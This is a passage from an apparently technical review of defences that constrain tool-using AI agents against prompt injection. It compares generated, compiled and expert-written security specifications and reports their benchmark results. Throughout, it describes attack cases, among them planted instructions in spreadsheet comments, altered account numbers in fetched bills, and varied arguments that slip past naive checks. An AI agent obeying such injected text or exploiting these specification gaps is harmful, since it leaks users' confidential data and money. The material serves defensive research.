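Tiffany and colleagues tested the specifications more severely than most researchers do. They assumed that the attacker controlled the agent completely, and checked whether any permitted sequence of calls would reach the attacker's goal. They also assumed that a second model, whenever it was asked a question, answered in the attacker's favor. For comparison, they also had a model generate an allowlist, a plain list of the tools the agent may use, for each task.

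On AgentDojo, Sapien blocked between 93.2% and 95.2% of 949 attacks, depending on the model, and the allowlists blocked between 82.7% and 86.8%. The gap was much wider on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks with over 600 tools, where Sapien blocked 64.6% of 212 attacks and the allowlists blocked 32.4%. Tiffany and colleagues wrote the Toolathlon attacks themselves and aimed them at tools that each task needs, which an allowlist can't forbid without breaking the task. Since real models resist some injections, the share of attacks that succeed in practice should be lower than the share left unblocked.

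Of the Toolathlon attacks that got past Sapien, 84% depended on the meaning of a text. One attacker, for example, wants the agent to call a rejected job candidate a "strong hire" in a summary that it has to write anyway. The agent uses the right tool and the right file, so a rule about either would not stop the attack. The other 16%, about a dozen attacks, got through because the model had written a looser specification than it could have. Often it had allowed changes anywhere in a folder or repository when the task needed one file.

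The specifications only slightly reduced the number of benign tasks that agents completed. On AgentDojo, the agents finished one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than without any policy. On the full Toolathlon set, the success rate stayed within 4% of the undefended agent's. When a specification did break a task, it was often because its author had never seen the data. One required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", as the user had typed it, but the database contained "London Luxury". The added time is a larger drawback. An average AgentDojo task took 12 to 62 seconds without a policy and 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, which spent most of that time writing the specification.

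*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath et al., 2026) uses Data Flow Control, a language from database research, and treats each tool's inputs and outputs as tables. A specification names a sink, states which records its arguments may come from, and includes a message for the agent in case of a violation. If a user wants to reorder a T-shirt, for example, the specification requires the product number in the shopping cart to come from that T-shirt's row in the order history, so a product number from an advertisement in the inbox would violate it.

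Summers and colleagues first had a model write these specifications for ten tasks and corrected the results by hand. They put a small, varied sample into the prompt as examples, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the specifications for the remaining tasks. For AgentDyn, a model also extracts facts from each request for the rules to refer to, such as names, account numbers and spending limits.

The prompt contains a good deal of expert knowledge. It instructs the model to guard every tool that sends data or money to a person, even if the task doesn't involve that tool. If the request authorizes no payments, the specification should block them all. The model should never restrict searches, because an agent legitimately tries many queries before finding what the user wants.

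On AgentDyn, with Qwen3 235B as the agent, no attack succeeded and the agent completed 61% of the tasks while under attack, 6.5 points more than without a defense. The specifications alone don't explain the improvement. With the same rules, task success fell 36.2 points below the undefended level when Summers and colleagues ended the run at the first violation, and 10.5 points below when they let the agent continue with only a general warning. The agent did better than the undefended one only when it was told which rule it had broken and where to find acceptable data.

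Summers and colleagues admit that some of their generated specifications may be too strict or irrelevant, and others too permissive or missing. On AgentDojo, the rules were so strict that one agent, Kimi K2.5, completed fewer tasks than it did without the defense. The examples in the prompt also resemble the test tasks. One example covers paying a recipient named in a bill from a website, and AgentDyn includes this kind of task. A company whose tasks differ from the examples may get worse specifications from the same model.

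### When the request points to untrusted text

All three systems are open to the objection that they rely on one language model to restrain another. The model that writes the rules can make mistakes, and an attacker might be able to influence it. Tiffany and colleagues reply that their generator normally sees only the user's request and the tools' documentation, and finishes before the agent has read anything else, so an injected instruction can't reach it. They add that turning one request into rules is a narrower job than carrying out a long task, which gives the model fewer chances to make mistakes.

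This answers the worry about influence well if the documentation is honest. ROPE and Sapien both assume it is, but Shi, Zhang and colleagues found that about one in nine MCP tools didn't match their descriptions. The reply is weaker against ordinary mistakes, since the cheaper routers in the ROPE tests also read only trusted text and still loosened rules that should have stayed strict.

The reply also has a limit that a better model can't remove, because the user's request sometimes leaves the decision to text that the user didn't write. In one AgentDyn task, the agent must fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it according to the instructions in the bill. The recipient's account number appears only in the bill, so the model can't use the request to check whether that number belongs to the electricity company or to an attacker who has altered the bill.

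ROPE blocks the payment, so the bill goes unpaid. In most of the 83 harmless tasks that failed because the right value appeared only in untrusted text, the enforcer likewise blocked the legitimate value, just as it would have blocked a planted one. In the seven successful attacks of this type, the specification had left the value unguarded, and the agent used the attacker's value.

The Data Flow Control prompt takes the opposite approach for such tasks and instructs the model to allow the payment if the account number appears in the fetched bill. A second model then checks whether somebody planted the number there. This lets the agent pay legitimate bills, but security again depends on a model that reads the attacker's text. If the attacker changes only the account number and adds no instruction, the bill may contain nothing suspicious for that model to find.

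Gaps in Sapien's specifications raise the same difficulty. For the request "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob", the model has to write the rest of the specification from the web page. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has in effect made the page part of the request, and that anyone able to edit the list could add a harmful task without any trickery. This argument is reasonable for a private list but less convincing for a shared document or an email thread, where others can write even though the user may mean to follow only one person's instructions. In their security test, the researchers counted any gap filled from an attacker's text as permission to do anything.

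### Compiling written rules

An organization's written rules can supply what a request leaves out. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compiles such rules into checks on tool calls. For AgentDojo's bank, one rule allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or who appear in the transaction history. It applies to every request, even if the user says only "pay the bill".

Yu and colleagues compared NOMOS with Progent, a system in which a model writes and updates a policy for each request. Both used the same open model with 26 billion parameters. Without a defense, 46.5% of attacks succeeded. Progent reduced this to 5.6% and NOMOS to zero. Twelve of the 16 attacks that succeeded against Progent involved two requests to pay a bill, neither of which included the recipient's account.

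However, the written rule didn't solve the problem of the bill. In one of these two tasks, the legitimate account number also appears only in the bill, so NOMOS blocks the legitimate payment too. The completion rate for benign tasks was 70.8% with NOMOS, 62.5% with Progent and 79.2% without a defense, but with only 16 user tasks, the difference between NOMOS and Progent isn't statistically reliable. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own, and they revised the bank policy after seeing it interfere with harmless tasks.

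The compiler works in four steps:

1. A program splits the policy document into clauses.
2. A model turns each clause into candidate rules, choosing conditions from a fixed list. It does this five times, and only rules that appear in most of the attempts survive.
3. A program compares each candidate with the tools' schemas and repairs or rejects those that can't work.
4. A program writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from.

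The third step matters because many candidates were unusable. Yu and colleagues compiled two policies for customer service agents from the benchmark τ²-bench, one for an airline and one for a retailer. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this requirement into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so the agent could never have authenticated anyone. The program repaired or rejected 37% of 79 airline candidates and 13% of 53 retail candidates. In a separate trial without the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules couldn't function.

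With the checked rules in force, violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of the airline agent's changes to data, and from 30.8% to 6.9% of the retail agent's. Yu and colleagues measured violations against a separate set of rules they had written by hand. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involved two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules. When the researchers enforced each set in turn on the airline tasks, the compiled rules did at least as well as the handwritten ones.

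The program can check whether a rule works, but not whether it means the same as its clause. In AgentDojo's travel setting, an attack wrote a calendar entry because the compiled rule was weaker than its clause. The bank's rules had a similar weakness. One clause requires the account holder to have asked for any change, but the check treats a payment as requested if the recipient is already in the transaction history. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, an injected instruction led the agent to send money to such a recipient. The user hadn't asked for these payments, but the benchmark doesn't count them as successful attacks because the money didn't go to the attacker.

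Compiled rules can also forbid too much. The airline's policy says that customers can't modify basic economy flights but may change the cabin, and the compiled rule blocked both. After an automatic repair broadened a rule in AgentDojo's Slack setting, attacks that led to an executed call fell from 15 of 105 to none, but completion of benign tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Much of the legitimate work there involves recipients or links that the agent discovers by reading, and the broader rule treats these like ones supplied by an attacker.

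### Learning from past runs

Records of earlier runs can reveal such mistakes before users encounter them. Yu and colleagues replay their compiled rules against transcripts of an undefended agent and count how often each rule would have blocked a call in a successful run. In a test with a telephone company's policy, one clause told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model reversed the clause, producing a rule that forbade payment requests for overdue bills. The rule passed every structural check, but in the replay it refused 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs.

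AgentGuardian learns the rules from traces of benign runs. These traces show what the agent's work requires, which helps avoid rules that block flows it needs. But they can't show whether the company approves of everything the agent did. If an assistant has been emailing salary summaries to a distribution list without anyone objecting, a system that learns from its traces may allow the flow. Rare tasks, such as sending annual bonus letters, may be missing from the traces.

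Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, learn from failures as well. A model drafts rules from the tools' specifications. Benign traces then show where the rules are too strict, and attacks that succeeded show where a condition is missing. After each revision, a program called Z3 searches for a case in which the rules would permit something that a stated security requirement forbids. If r is a description of a call and its circumstances and v is the decision to allow or deny it, Z3 looks for a pair (r, v) such that

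r is a possible case, the rules yield v, and v violates the requirement.

If Z3 finds a counterexample, the model has to revise the rules. If it finds none, the rules satisfy the requirement in every case that the descriptions can express, and administrators review them before use. This is a stronger guarantee than testing on examples can give, but it covers only stated requirements and assumes that the descriptions are correct. While the agent runs, a model fills in some of the details, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. The text that this model interprets may include the attacker's, so it lacks the protection that the rules' author gets from seeing only trusted text.

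Rules fitted to one set of tools and tasks may work badly for another. Suppose a company applies rules learned from a banking agent to an agent that books travel. The benign traces used to decide where to loosen the rules came from banking, so the rules might stop attacks on the travel agent only because they block most of its work. The company could check for this beforehand by testing the rules on the travel agent's successful runs.

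## How much a better specification changes attacks blocked and tasks completed

Who writes a specification matters only if better specifications produce better results. An expert may be worth the cost if a careful specification stops many more attacks and lets the agent complete more tasks. If the difference is small, a company can use a specification written by a model or supplied by a tool provider. To measure the difference, researchers have to change only the specification and keep the enforcer and the tasks the same. Few have done this, and the most direct attempt is a small part of Jiang and colleagues' work on ChainCaps.

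### Results with good manifests

Jiang and colleagues first tested ChainCaps with "gold" manifests, which they treat as correct. They used 82 tasks of their own with real tools. Fifty-six are attacks in 12 categories, such as mixing restricted data with public data or sending data to an address outside the permitted scope. The other 26 are legitimate workflows, such as writing a report or sending an approved message. Five models each attempted every task three times with ChainCaps and three times without.

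| Model | Attack success without ChainCaps | Attack success with ChainCaps | Benign completion with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

Without ChainCaps, all five models completed every legitimate task, so the two scores of 96% amount to a loss of about one task in 26. No attack succeeded in seven of the 12 categories. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved scripts, shells or indirect injection, and a better manifest would not necessarily have stopped them. ChainCaps also blocked all 46 recorded attacks adapted from two other benchmarks and 14 out of 14 deliberate attempts to get around the budgets.

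The definition of a successful attack favors the gold manifests. Jiang and colleagues count an attack as successful if restricted data reaches, or is used to authorize, a sink outside its source's budget. The manifest sets that budget, so if a gold manifest wrongly allowed salary data to go out by email, the test would not count the email as a leak. The results therefore show how well ChainCaps enforces its manifests, but not whether a company would agree with what the manifests allow.

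### Three manifests for one enforcer

The researchers then ran ChainCaps with manifests of three qualities.

| Manifests | Attack blocking rate | Benign completion |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100.0% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50.0% |

Jiang and colleagues don't report how many attacks or legitimate tasks they used in this comparison, or how many people wrote the expert and checklist manifests. With 56 or fewer attacks, rates of 90.9% and 27.3% are both possible only if the number of attacks is a multiple of 11. So they can't have scored each of the 56 attacks from the main experiment once, and they may have used as few as 11.

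If there were 11 attacks, the expert manifests blocked all of them, the checklist manifests blocked ten and the naive manifests blocked three. A difference of one attack is too small to establish whether expert manifests do better than checklist ones, because ten out of 11 is compatible with a true blocking rate from about 62% to 98% (a 95% interval).

The gap between the expert and naive manifests is much harder to attribute to luck. If the two were equally good, a difference as large as 11 to 3 would arise about once in a thousand such tests. That estimate depends on the attacks being independent, and they may not be, because one bad entry can let several through. The 50% figure for lost tasks is less certain because it could mean 13 tasks out of 26 or 1 out of 2.

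Even so, the manifest appears to matter more than any single part of the enforcer. Replacing expert manifests with naive ones lowered the blocking rate by 73 percentage points. In a separate test on recorded runs, removing parts of ChainCaps lowered it by at most 17 points. The two tests used different attacks, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

### How a manifest can be too loose and too strict at once

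The naive manifests did badly on both attacks blocked and tasks completed. This is possible because some entries in a manifest can be too permissive while others are too strict.

Suppose that the author of a manifest for the salary example confuses the two sources and writes

Init(salaries) = {show, mail, web}
Init(benchmarks) = {show}
Pass(summarize) = {show, mail, web}.

The salary entry is too wide, and the benchmark entry is too narrow. An attacker on the distribution list plants an instruction in a comment in the spreadsheet, telling the agent to email the whole table to the list. The agent opens the file, and the table gets the budget

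B(table) = Init(salaries) = {show, mail, web}.

The call to send_email requires "mail", which is in the budget, so the enforcer allows the leak. On another day, the manager asks the agent to summarize the public benchmarks and email the summary to the same list. Its budget is

B(summary) = {show, mail, web} ∩ {show} = {show}.

"Mail" is missing, so the enforcer blocks a message that contains nothing secret.

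The narrow entry can stop an attack by accident. If the agent has read the benchmark page before it opens the spreadsheet, the budget of its whole context has shrunk to {show}, and the enforcer blocks the salary email too. But an attacker can plant the instruction where the agent will find it without reading that page. The manager who wants the benchmarks has to have the agent read it. Extra strictness in the wrong place therefore protects poorly against attacks and reliably blocks people who need the flow.

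A narrow entry also blocks unrelated data. After the agent opens the benchmark page, it can't email even a lunch invitation until the context budget resets.

Jiang and colleagues don't list the entries that caused the failures in their test, so the example shows only one way those failures could have happened. Karunanithi's experiments support the general explanation, since the models that wrote manifests from descriptions alone made both kinds of error.

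### Generated rules that mostly err on the strict side

Zhang and colleagues compared rules from different sources on AgentDyn, keeping their enforcer (ActGov) and the agent (DeepSeek V4 Pro) fixed. Three models wrote and revised rules over five rounds, with the same prompts and training cases and no human review. The main version of ActGov used rules that GPT-5.5 proposed over ten rounds and people reviewed. The researchers also tested rules developed for AgentDojo, which has different tasks.

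| Rules | Benign completion | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcer | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Proposed by GPT-5.5, with human review | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Written by DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.3% | 0.7% |
| Written by Qwen3.6-Flash or MiniMax-M2.5 | 28.3% to 31.7% | 0.4% to 0.7% |
| Developed for AgentDojo | 10.0% | 0.0% |

No attack succeeded under the rules developed for other tasks, and the other rules were almost as good at preventing attacks. But the rules developed for other tasks let the agent complete only six of the 60 legitimate tasks, compared with 36 under the human-reviewed rules. The reverse swap, using AgentDyn rules instead of AgentDojo rules on AgentDojo, reduced completion from 75.5% to 22.4%, and again no attack succeeded.

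The way Zhang and colleagues generate rules partly explains this. They prompt the model to prefer conservative changes and to use evidence from attacks only to remove or restrict permissions. Only the legitimate runs can show that a rule is too strict. A weak model writing rules this way therefore tends to block too much. The ChainCaps comparison, where naive manifests also let most attacks through, suggests that this isn't true of automatic generation in general.

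The attack results also could not differ much, because only 8.6% of attacks on this agent succeeded without any enforcer. A loose rule would therefore often have gone unnoticed. The researchers split the attack cases between training and testing, but the same user task appears in many cases, so whoever wrote the rules may have seen legitimate tasks that later appeared in the test.

The agent completed four more tasks with the human-reviewed rules than with DeepSeek's, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human review. The reviewed rules also came from a different model and used twice as many rounds and training cases. The amount of training material may matter less than which model writes the rules. Halving DeepSeek's training cases reduced completion by two tasks, while the gap between DeepSeek and the weakest of the three models was 15 tasks.

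In the reverse experiment, Yu and colleagues kept their compiled rules and changed the agent. The weak rule in AgentDojo's travel setting let an attack write a calendar entry with both a Gemma model and a Llama model as the agent. A second attack succeeded only with Llama, which emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in the request. The written policy didn't forbid this. A gap in a specification can thus remain open when a company changes its model, though attacks may exploit different gaps with a different model.

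Yu and colleagues' results also show that a benchmark can count an attack as successful even when no harmful call ran. By AgentDojo's score, attacks succeeded in 10.5% of the Slack cases with Llama, but Yu and colleagues checked which calls had actually run and found no harmful ones in that setting. The benchmark sometimes counts calls that the agent attempted but the enforcer blocked, or attacks that aim only at the agent's written answer.

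### What more labels add

Specifications also differ in how many distinctions they make. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcer for systems in which several agents divide up a task. The enforcer delays irreversible actions until it has connected the steps that led to them. A language model assigns labels from a fixed list, and a program then blocks the combinations its rules forbid.

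The standard list has seven labels. Two mark sources (sensitive data and credentials), four mark sinks (sending data out, running code, running privileged commands and destructive changes), and one marks attempts to override instructions. The ten-label list adds labels for three less obvious risks:

- combining permitted facts into a revealing profile of a person
- linking anonymous records to an identity
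- hiding restricted data in file names or formatting.

The 14-label list adds payments, changes to access rights, public posts and impersonation. Dai and colleagues don't say which labels the four-label list contains.

| Specification | Attack success rate | Harmless workflows wrongly blocked | Benign completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 labels | 22.1% | 5.4% | 88.7% |
| 7 labels | 12.7% | 5.9% | 90.6% |
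| 10 labels | 10.4% | 6.1% | 91.2% |
| 14 labels | 8.9% | 7.4% | 91.5% |
| 7 labels, but only 3 follow the data between agents | 22.8% | 6.3% | 88.7% |

The first three additional labels reduced attack success by 9.4 percentage points, and the next seven by only 3.8. Going from ten labels to 14 prevented about seven more attacks out of 440 but raised wrongful blocks by 1.3 points. The difference between seven and ten labels could be chance, since the 95% interval for attack success with seven labels runs from 9.9% to 16.2%. Dai and colleagues don't explain why completion of benign tasks rose along with wrongful blocks.

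A longer list of labels protects data only if the labels move with the data. When four of the seven labels stayed at the step where they first appeared, attack success rose to 22.8%, slightly above the rate with four labels. With the same seven labels, average attack success ranged from 8.0% to 12.7% depending on which of six models assigned them, so choosing a better model helped about as much as doubling the number of labels.

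These results apply only indirectly to a manifest for one agent. In the attacks, a harmful request can come from the user, who might ask the agent to extract a secret token from a configuration file and email it. The extra labels also came with extra rules, so the experiment measures what a broader specification covers rather than how much accuracy matters for a fixed set of labels. A rule for payments can miss a payment that nobody has classified as a sink, and a payment label doesn't help if the model fails to apply it.

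### Missing rules and loosely written ones

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) simulates what happens when rules are missing at random. The simulated agent has 13 tasks and 12 tools, and the attacker controls it completely. Each run gets a score from 0 to 10 for its worst unauthorized action. Writing a file scores 3, sending an email 5, changing an industrial control setting 9, and sending out confidential data 10.

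| Chance that each rule is present | Average harm with the rules alone | Average harm with human review added |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 20% | 7.60 | 6.80 |
| 40% | 5.32 | 4.43 |
| 60% | 3.21 | 2.17 |
| 80% | 1.62 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.27 |

Harm falls fairly steadily as rules are added, and adding the last fifth of the rules still cuts it by more than half. An average harm of 1.62 can come from a few serious leaks among many harmless runs as well as from slight harm in every run. Some harm remains with every rule in place, because an agent can put a false statement in a report it's allowed to write.

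In the simulation, a missing rule always permits an action, so the results don't show how mistakes would affect legitimate tasks. The reviewer is also simulated. With all rules present, the policy permits exactly the actions that the test counts as authorized, so the low score is partly true by definition, as with ChainCaps' gold manifests.

Aljumaily and colleagues also compared four kinds of rules on a real model, Qwen2.5-7B, running the same tasks. The simplest is a list of permitted tools. The next two check a tool call's arguments, but only one of them defends against tricks such as a web address that merely ends like an approved one. The last allows only actions that the user's request authorizes, and it also restricts what the agent may send after reading confidential data.

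| Rules | Attack success with Qwen2.5-7B | Benign completion with Qwen2.5-7B | Working attack variants admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 99% | Not applicable |
| Permitted tools | 67% | 99% | 27 of 33 |
| Naive argument checks | 21% | 100% | 18 of 33 |
| Hardened argument checks | 22% | 95% | 6 of 33 |
| Rules for the specific task | 8% | 99% | 1 of 33 |

The task-specific rules stopped far more attacks than a tool list did, with no measurable loss of legitimate work. Each kind of rules had only 78 legitimate runs, so the differences in completion could be chance. The model is small, but the results agree in direction with the ChainCaps comparison, where better manifests increased both attacks blocked and tasks completed.

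Both kinds of argument checks did equally well in the test with the real model, because the planted instructions always used the same wording and nothing prompted the model to disguise its calls. The last column shows the difference between them by counting the variants that each set of rules would admit. In a simulation where the attacker tried different arguments up to 25 times, attacks succeeded 85% of the time against the naive checks and 31% against the hardened ones. A benchmark with fixed attacks can therefore miss a weakness that a determined attacker would find.

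### What a list of sinks leaves out

A specification's author can't tell from a list of sinks alone, even a complete one, which calls are dangerous. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) compares three tools that run the same kind of system command. The first runs whatever text the agent supplies, the second replaces that text with a fixed command, and the third accepts only commands from an approved list. A specification that records only "runs commands" has to treat all three alike. Forbidding untrusted input would needlessly restrict the second tool and perhaps the third, while permitting it would let an attacker exploit the first.

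Cui's program, AgentSecGraph, searches source code for sensitive operations and records the context of each, including where its input comes from and which checks protect it. In nine test cases, a description that named only the operation retained 20.0% of the relevant facts and none of the five known checks. The program's full description retained 91.1% of the facts and all five checks. The difference is largely due to the design of the comparison, because the shorter description leaves out checks by definition. The test didn't measure whether the extra facts lead to a better specification or stop any attacks.

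A crude list might restrict many harmless calls. In a separate check, Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviors in real agent software. One was a confirmed vulnerability and another was awaiting further investigation. The other 20 didn't qualify as vulnerabilities under the conditions tested, because of existing protections or limits on use. A rule that blocked all 22 could have stopped legitimate work in up to 20 cases. The sample is too small and selective to estimate how often this happens elsewhere.

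A program that reads code could fill in some of this context automatically. AgentSecGraph analyzed 67 code repositories in 51 minutes and found 23,866 sensitive operations, but it could connect only 41% of them to an input. The share was 84% for operations that write files, 11% for calls to external tools and 2% for operations that control a browser. The analysis is therefore least informative about some of the tools most likely to communicate with outsiders. It also starts from a list of known kinds of operations, so it can't discover a kind of sink missing from the list. Cui recommends keeping such lists and adding context to them.

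### Choosing between experts, checklists and generators

The evidence supports spending effort on the specification, but it doesn't show that a security expert has to write it. If the ChainCaps test used 11 attacks, the checklist was almost certainly better than the naive method, and its result differed from the experts' by one blocked attack. A company that knows its own rules could reasonably start with a checklist and reserve experts for unusual tools and for data whose loss would be serious.

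The same test is weak evidence against automatic generation, even though a generator produced its naive manifests. Jiang and colleagues list as future work a generator that infers tools' roles from documentation and observed behavior, which would give it more information than the naive generator had. Karunanithi's results also suggest that a strong model given the organization's rule makes far fewer mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a company using generated rules should first check which legitimate tasks they block, because rules can have a low attack success rate and still stop most of the work.

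None of these experiments gives people and models the same information and compares their specifications on the same tasks. One that did would have several requirements:

1. **The setting.** The researchers choose one enforcer, several agent models and a catalog of perhaps 50 tools. They also write a company policy about data, including some cases where an author has to use judgment.
2. **The authors.** Security experts, administrators with a checklist and administrators without one each write a specification from the same documents. Language models do so too, once with the policy and once without, and people review some of the results. Each group needs many authors, since Karunanithi found that mistakes cluster by author, and one unusually careful expert would say little about experts in general.
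3. **The tests.** A separate team writes the attacks and legitimate tasks from the policy without seeing any specification. To detect a difference as large as 100% against 91% about four times in five would take roughly 90 attacks for each specification.
4. **The attackers.** Some attackers read each specification and look for its gaps, because fixed attacks may not find them.
5. **The scoring.** The researchers judge whether the calls that actually ran violated the company's policy, without using any author's specification as the standard. They report blocked attacks, completed tasks and the time each author spent.

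*ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes an enforcer with explicit rules, recommends two further checks for such rules. Rule-coverage tests show which rules the test cases never use. Mutation tests introduce deliberate mistakes into the rules to see whether the test cases catch them. If the researchers widened one salary entry and every test still passed, they would know that their attacks did not test the access it added.

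The experiment would also need a reference specification that an independent panel had agreed on. If the experts' specifications performed as well as the reference but the administrators' caused tasks to fail, the checklist would need more questions about legitimate work. If models given the policy matched the experts, companies could use people mainly to write the policy and review doubtful entries. If the reference also caused many tasks to fail, hiring better authors would not fix the problem.

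## Whether to judge single attacks or the whole catalog

Most of the comparisons so far score a specification by the share of attacks it stops. Karunanithi argues that this score is misleading, because an attacker who wants confidential data needs only one unblocked route. Suppose a company's agent can read 60 confidential sources, and the manifest wrongly lets data from five of them go to any website. If a tester tries to steal from each source once, the enforcer blocks 55 of the 60 attempts, or 92%. But if the salary spreadsheet is among the five, the correct entries for the other 55 don't protect it.

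Karunanithi therefore scores whole catalogs. He tests every confidential source in a catalog and calls the catalog vulnerable if the enforcer accepts at least one path from any of them to an outside sink. Catalog vulnerability is the share of catalogs that are vulnerable.

The choice of unit can greatly change a figure. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) looked for tools that could help an attacker by bringing in hostile text, reading private data or sending data out. They confirmed at least one of these abilities in 8.7% of 12,230 MCP tools, but 27.2% of the 1,360 servers had at least one such tool.

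### One wrong entry is enough

Let M be the number of confidential sources, and suppose that the author gets each source's entry wrong with probability p, independently of the others. "Wrong" here means an over-permission that lets the data leave the company. The chance that one entry is right is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them are right is (1 − p)ᴹ. The chance of at least one hole is therefore

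1 − (1 − p)ᴹ.

With p = 0.08, this gives

- 1 − 0.92³ ≈ 0.22 for 3 confidential sources
- 1 − 0.92⁶⁰ ≈ 0.99 for 60 confidential sources.

The attack blocking rate is 0.92 in both cases. Each attack targets one source and succeeds only if that source's entry is wrong, so the rate is 1 − p however many sources there are.

Karunanithi checked this with the ChainCaps software. He generated artificial catalogs in which 30% of the tools were confidential sources, and put errors into their entries at random. He then sent each source's data through up to two transforms to an attacker's web address. The table shows the results for 2,000 catalogs of each size at an error rate of 8%.

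| Tools | Confidential sources | Attack blocking rate | Vulnerable catalogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 92.0% | 21.8% |
| 50 | 15 | 92.1% | 71.0% |
| 100 | 30 | 91.9% | 91.2% |
| 200 | 60 | 92.0% | 99.4% |
| 400 | 120 | 92.1% | 100.0% |

Karunanithi chose the 8% as an illustration. He points out that the rise in the last column follows from the formula and isn't a discovery about agents. With correct manifests, no catalog was vulnerable, whatever its size.

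The relevant number is how many confidential sources one agent can reach. In an example from Anthropic's *advanced tool use*, connecting five MCP servers gives an agent 58 tools. If 17 of them returned confidential data, about the same share as in the simulation, an 8% error rate would leave at least one hole in 76% of such catalogs. A much larger collection may pose less risk than its size suggests. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (2026) describes a service with 8,252 public tools, but each request can use only those on an allowlist. A company can therefore lower its risk without improving any entry, by removing sources that an agent doesn't need.

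### How accurate the author would have to be

Suppose a company will accept a 5% chance of having a hole somewhere. Writing ε for that target and solving 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ = ε for p gives the highest error rate it can tolerate:

p_max = 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/M) ≈ ε/M.

For 3 confidential sources, p_max is 1.7%, or one wrong entry in 59. For 60 sources, it is 0.086%, or one in about 1,170. Doubling the number of sources roughly halves the error rate the company can tolerate.

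Showing that an author is this reliable would be hard. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.086%, a company would have to check about 3,500 of the author's entries and find no mistakes. Testing the 60 entries the company uses is far less work.

### Why later steps don't repair a wrong entry

ChainCaps intersects budgets whenever data passes through a tool, so one might hope that a later step would remove a permission that the author granted by mistake. Suppose the correct budget for the salaries is {show}, but the author writes {show, web}. If the agent summarizes the file, the result gets

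B(summary) = Pass(summarize) ∩ Init(salaries) = {show, mail, web} ∩ {show, web} = {show, web}.

The mistaken permission survives because everything in the calculation allows it. A stricter input or transform would remove it, but an attacker can inject an instruction to avoid both. Jiang and colleagues' theorem doesn't help, because it assumes the initial budget is correct.

Karunanithi's runs agreed with the formula, so passing data through transforms gave no protection. This was partly because he designed the transforms to add no limits of their own and each path to read only one source. A catalog with strict transforms might block some paths that his catalogs left open.

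He also replayed the catalogs in OpenAPPA, an implementation of the enforcer that Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues describe in *APPA* (2026). OpenAPPA attaches a set of permitted readers to everything the agent has read so far. It made the same decision as ChainCaps on all 488,400 paths across 16,500 catalogs. This shows that the problem isn't specific to ChainCaps, though the close agreement is less surprising given that the paths were simple and both programs used the same mistaken entries.

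### When the mistakes have a common cause

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, which is unlikely if one person or model writes the whole manifest. An author who thinks search results are harmless will probably make the same mistake for every internal search tool. Karunanithi calculated what happens in a catalog of 200 tools, 60 of them confidential sources, when the author decides about several sources at once. The error rate is again 8%.

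| Sources covered by each decision | Independent decisions | Chance of at least one hole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 99.3% |
| 5 | 12 | 63.2% |
| 20 | 3 | 22.1% |
| 60 | 1 | 8.0% |

He used the manifests that fifteen language models had written for the same 19 confidential sources to find out where real authors fall in this range. If the models' mistakes had been independent and equally likely, their totals would have differed only by chance. With the organization's rule in the prompt, the totals ranged from 0 to 17, and their variance was 9.2 times what independence would produce.

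He explains this with an author-effect model. Every author has a personal error rate, which varies around the average p, and makes mistakes independently at that rate. A correlation ρ describes how much authors differ. At ρ = 0 they all have the same error rate, and at ρ = 1 each author gets either every entry right or every entry wrong. For S sources, the variance of the authors' totals is larger than under independence by the factor

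D = 1 + (S − 1)ρ.

With D = 9.16 and S = 19, ρ = 8.16/18 ≈ 0.45.

At this correlation and an average error rate of 8%, a catalog of 200 tools has a hole with probability r = 0.35, compared with 0.99 under independence. Karunanithi converts this into an effective number of decisions, which is how many independent entries would carry the same risk:

M_eff = ln(1 − r) / ln(1 − p) = ln 0.65 / ln 0.92 ≈ 5.2.

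The risk is that of about 5 independent decisions (95% interval 3.4 to 9.2), not 60. For manifests that the models wrote without the rule, the estimate is 8.2 (4.6 to 24.2). With the correlation of 0.45, a company with 200 tools could also meet the 5% target with nearly 1% of entries wrong, instead of less than 0.1%.

Clustering doesn't reduce the average number of wrong entries, which is 60 × 0.08 = 4.8 in either case. Under independence, almost every catalog contains a few of them. When mistakes cluster, about 35% of the catalogs contain all of them, so a vulnerable catalog has an average of

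4.8 / 0.35 ≈ 13.7

wrong entries. Holes are rarer, but where they occur they expose nearly three times as many sources.

The figure of 5 decisions is a rough estimate from a preprint by a single independent researcher, who added it after workshop reviewers asked for it. Much of the correlation reflects the gap between the small models and the three Claude models. Karunanithi measured the correlation where 35% to 64% of the entries were wrong and assumed that it also holds where 8% are wrong. His earlier data, from seven models and nine sources, could not rule out independence.

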